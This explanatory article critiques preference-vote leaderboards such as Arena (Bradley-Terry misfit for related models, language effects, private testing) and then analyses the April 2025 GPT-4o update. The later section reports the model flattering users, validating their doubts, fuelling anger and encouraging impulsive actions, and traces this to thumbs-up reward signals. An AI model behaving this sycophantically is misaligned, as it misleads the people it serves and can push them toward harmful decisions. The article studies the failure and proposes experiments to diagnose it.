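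The votes also test the Bradley–Terry model's promise that two models' scores are enough to predict how often one will beat the other. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found that it fails for closely related models. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its votes against its smaller sibling, Llama 3 8B, when voters picked a winner. Their results against other models implied 60.3%. To measure the effect, the researchers added a multiplier $k$ to the model:

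$$\log\frac{P(i\text{ beats }j)}{P(j\text{ beats }i)}=k\,(s_i-s_j)$$

Ordinary Bradley–Terry sets $k$ at 1 for every pair. $k$ was 1.37 for pairs of versions of the same model and 1.12 for other pairs from the same company, relative to pairs of unrelated models. At 1.37, a predicted win rate of 70% becomes 76%. A likely reason is that related models write similar responses, so voters judge them on the few details that differ, while a choice between very different responses depends more on taste.

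The correction barely changed the order of the leaderboard. Arena's scores are therefore a good guide to which of two related models people prefer, but they underestimate how often the better one wins. A company that wants to know how much its new version has improved should compare it directly with the old one.

Single votes are harder to predict. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 89,000 votes from 2025 and found that a single ranking gave the winning response at least a 70% chance of winning in only 10.3% of them. This doesn't necessarily mean the ranking is wrong, because Arena often pairs models of similar strength, and when people are evenly split, the correct prediction is close to 50%. Still, a model's place on the leaderboard is a weak guide to which response a particular visitor will choose.

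Moondra and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to language. The top five models overall moved by 5 to 14 places on average in rankings for separate language families. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) also found pairs of models whose order reverses between languages. Some of the movement may be noise, since Moondra and colleagues ranked 52 models from groups with as few as 50 votes, or about two appearances per model.

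They also report that five rankings "cover" over 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the single ranking. A vote counts as covered if at least one of the five rankings predicts it well, even if the researchers didn't choose that ranking in advance. By that rule, a ranking and its exact reverse would cover every vote between models with very different scores. To show that the rankings help predict individual votes, the researchers would have to choose one for each visitor before seeing the vote, for instance based on the language of the prompt.

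Arena's way of collecting votes causes other problems. According to Bakshi and colleagues, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents private testing of models and uneven sampling. If a company privately tests ten versions and publishes the best, part of that version's lead is luck. A survey with sliders would have the same problem. Small leads are also fragile, as the title of *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) indicates.

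The question visitors are asked also limits what their votes can show. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) concludes from earlier criticism that votes of this kind favour responses that seem helpful, and that these votes only weakly reflect accuracy, honesty and safety. A visitor who asks about an unfamiliar subject may be unable to tell which response is correct, and a finer scale wouldn't help them do so.

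### Thumbs and the flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI partly blamed its use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal in training, and acknowledged that such feedback can favour agreeable responses.

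Besides the thumbs change, OpenAI had altered how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The table illustrates how this could happen, using invented scores for two responses to someone's poor business plan.

| Response | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total with thumbs at quarter weight | Total with thumbs at full weight |
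|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Flattering | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The flattering response scores higher than the candid one only when thumbs ratings have enough weight. OpenAI hasn't published the weights it actually used or reported training the same model with and without the thumbs data, so its account makes their role plausible but doesn't show how large it was.

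OpenAI's account gives even less reason to blame the yes/no format. Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, with seemingly positive results. It normally judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns, but it didn't say which of these had looked good. People who enjoy flattery may well also prefer the flattering response in a comparison or rate it highly on a slider. By contrast, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

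Timing explains GPT‑4o's sycophancy better than the question format does. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the problem, OpenAI said it "focused too much on short-term feedback". Someone who has just heard that their business plan is brilliant may press thumbs-up, then regret it after losing money on the plan. The people who press the buttons may also differ from those who don't. Methods such as KTO can train a chatbot on yes/no labels, but they can't correct labels that record the wrong judgement.

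OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations by randomly assigning users to rate a response with a thumbs up or down or to compare it with another, and asking half of each group immediately and the other half a week later. If flattering responses did well in both formats on the first day and badly in both a week later, the cause would be the timing, whereas if they did well only with thumbs ratings, it would be the format. Inviting a random sample of users to answer, and following up with those who ignored the invitation, would also show how much people who choose to give thumbs ratings differ from everyone else.
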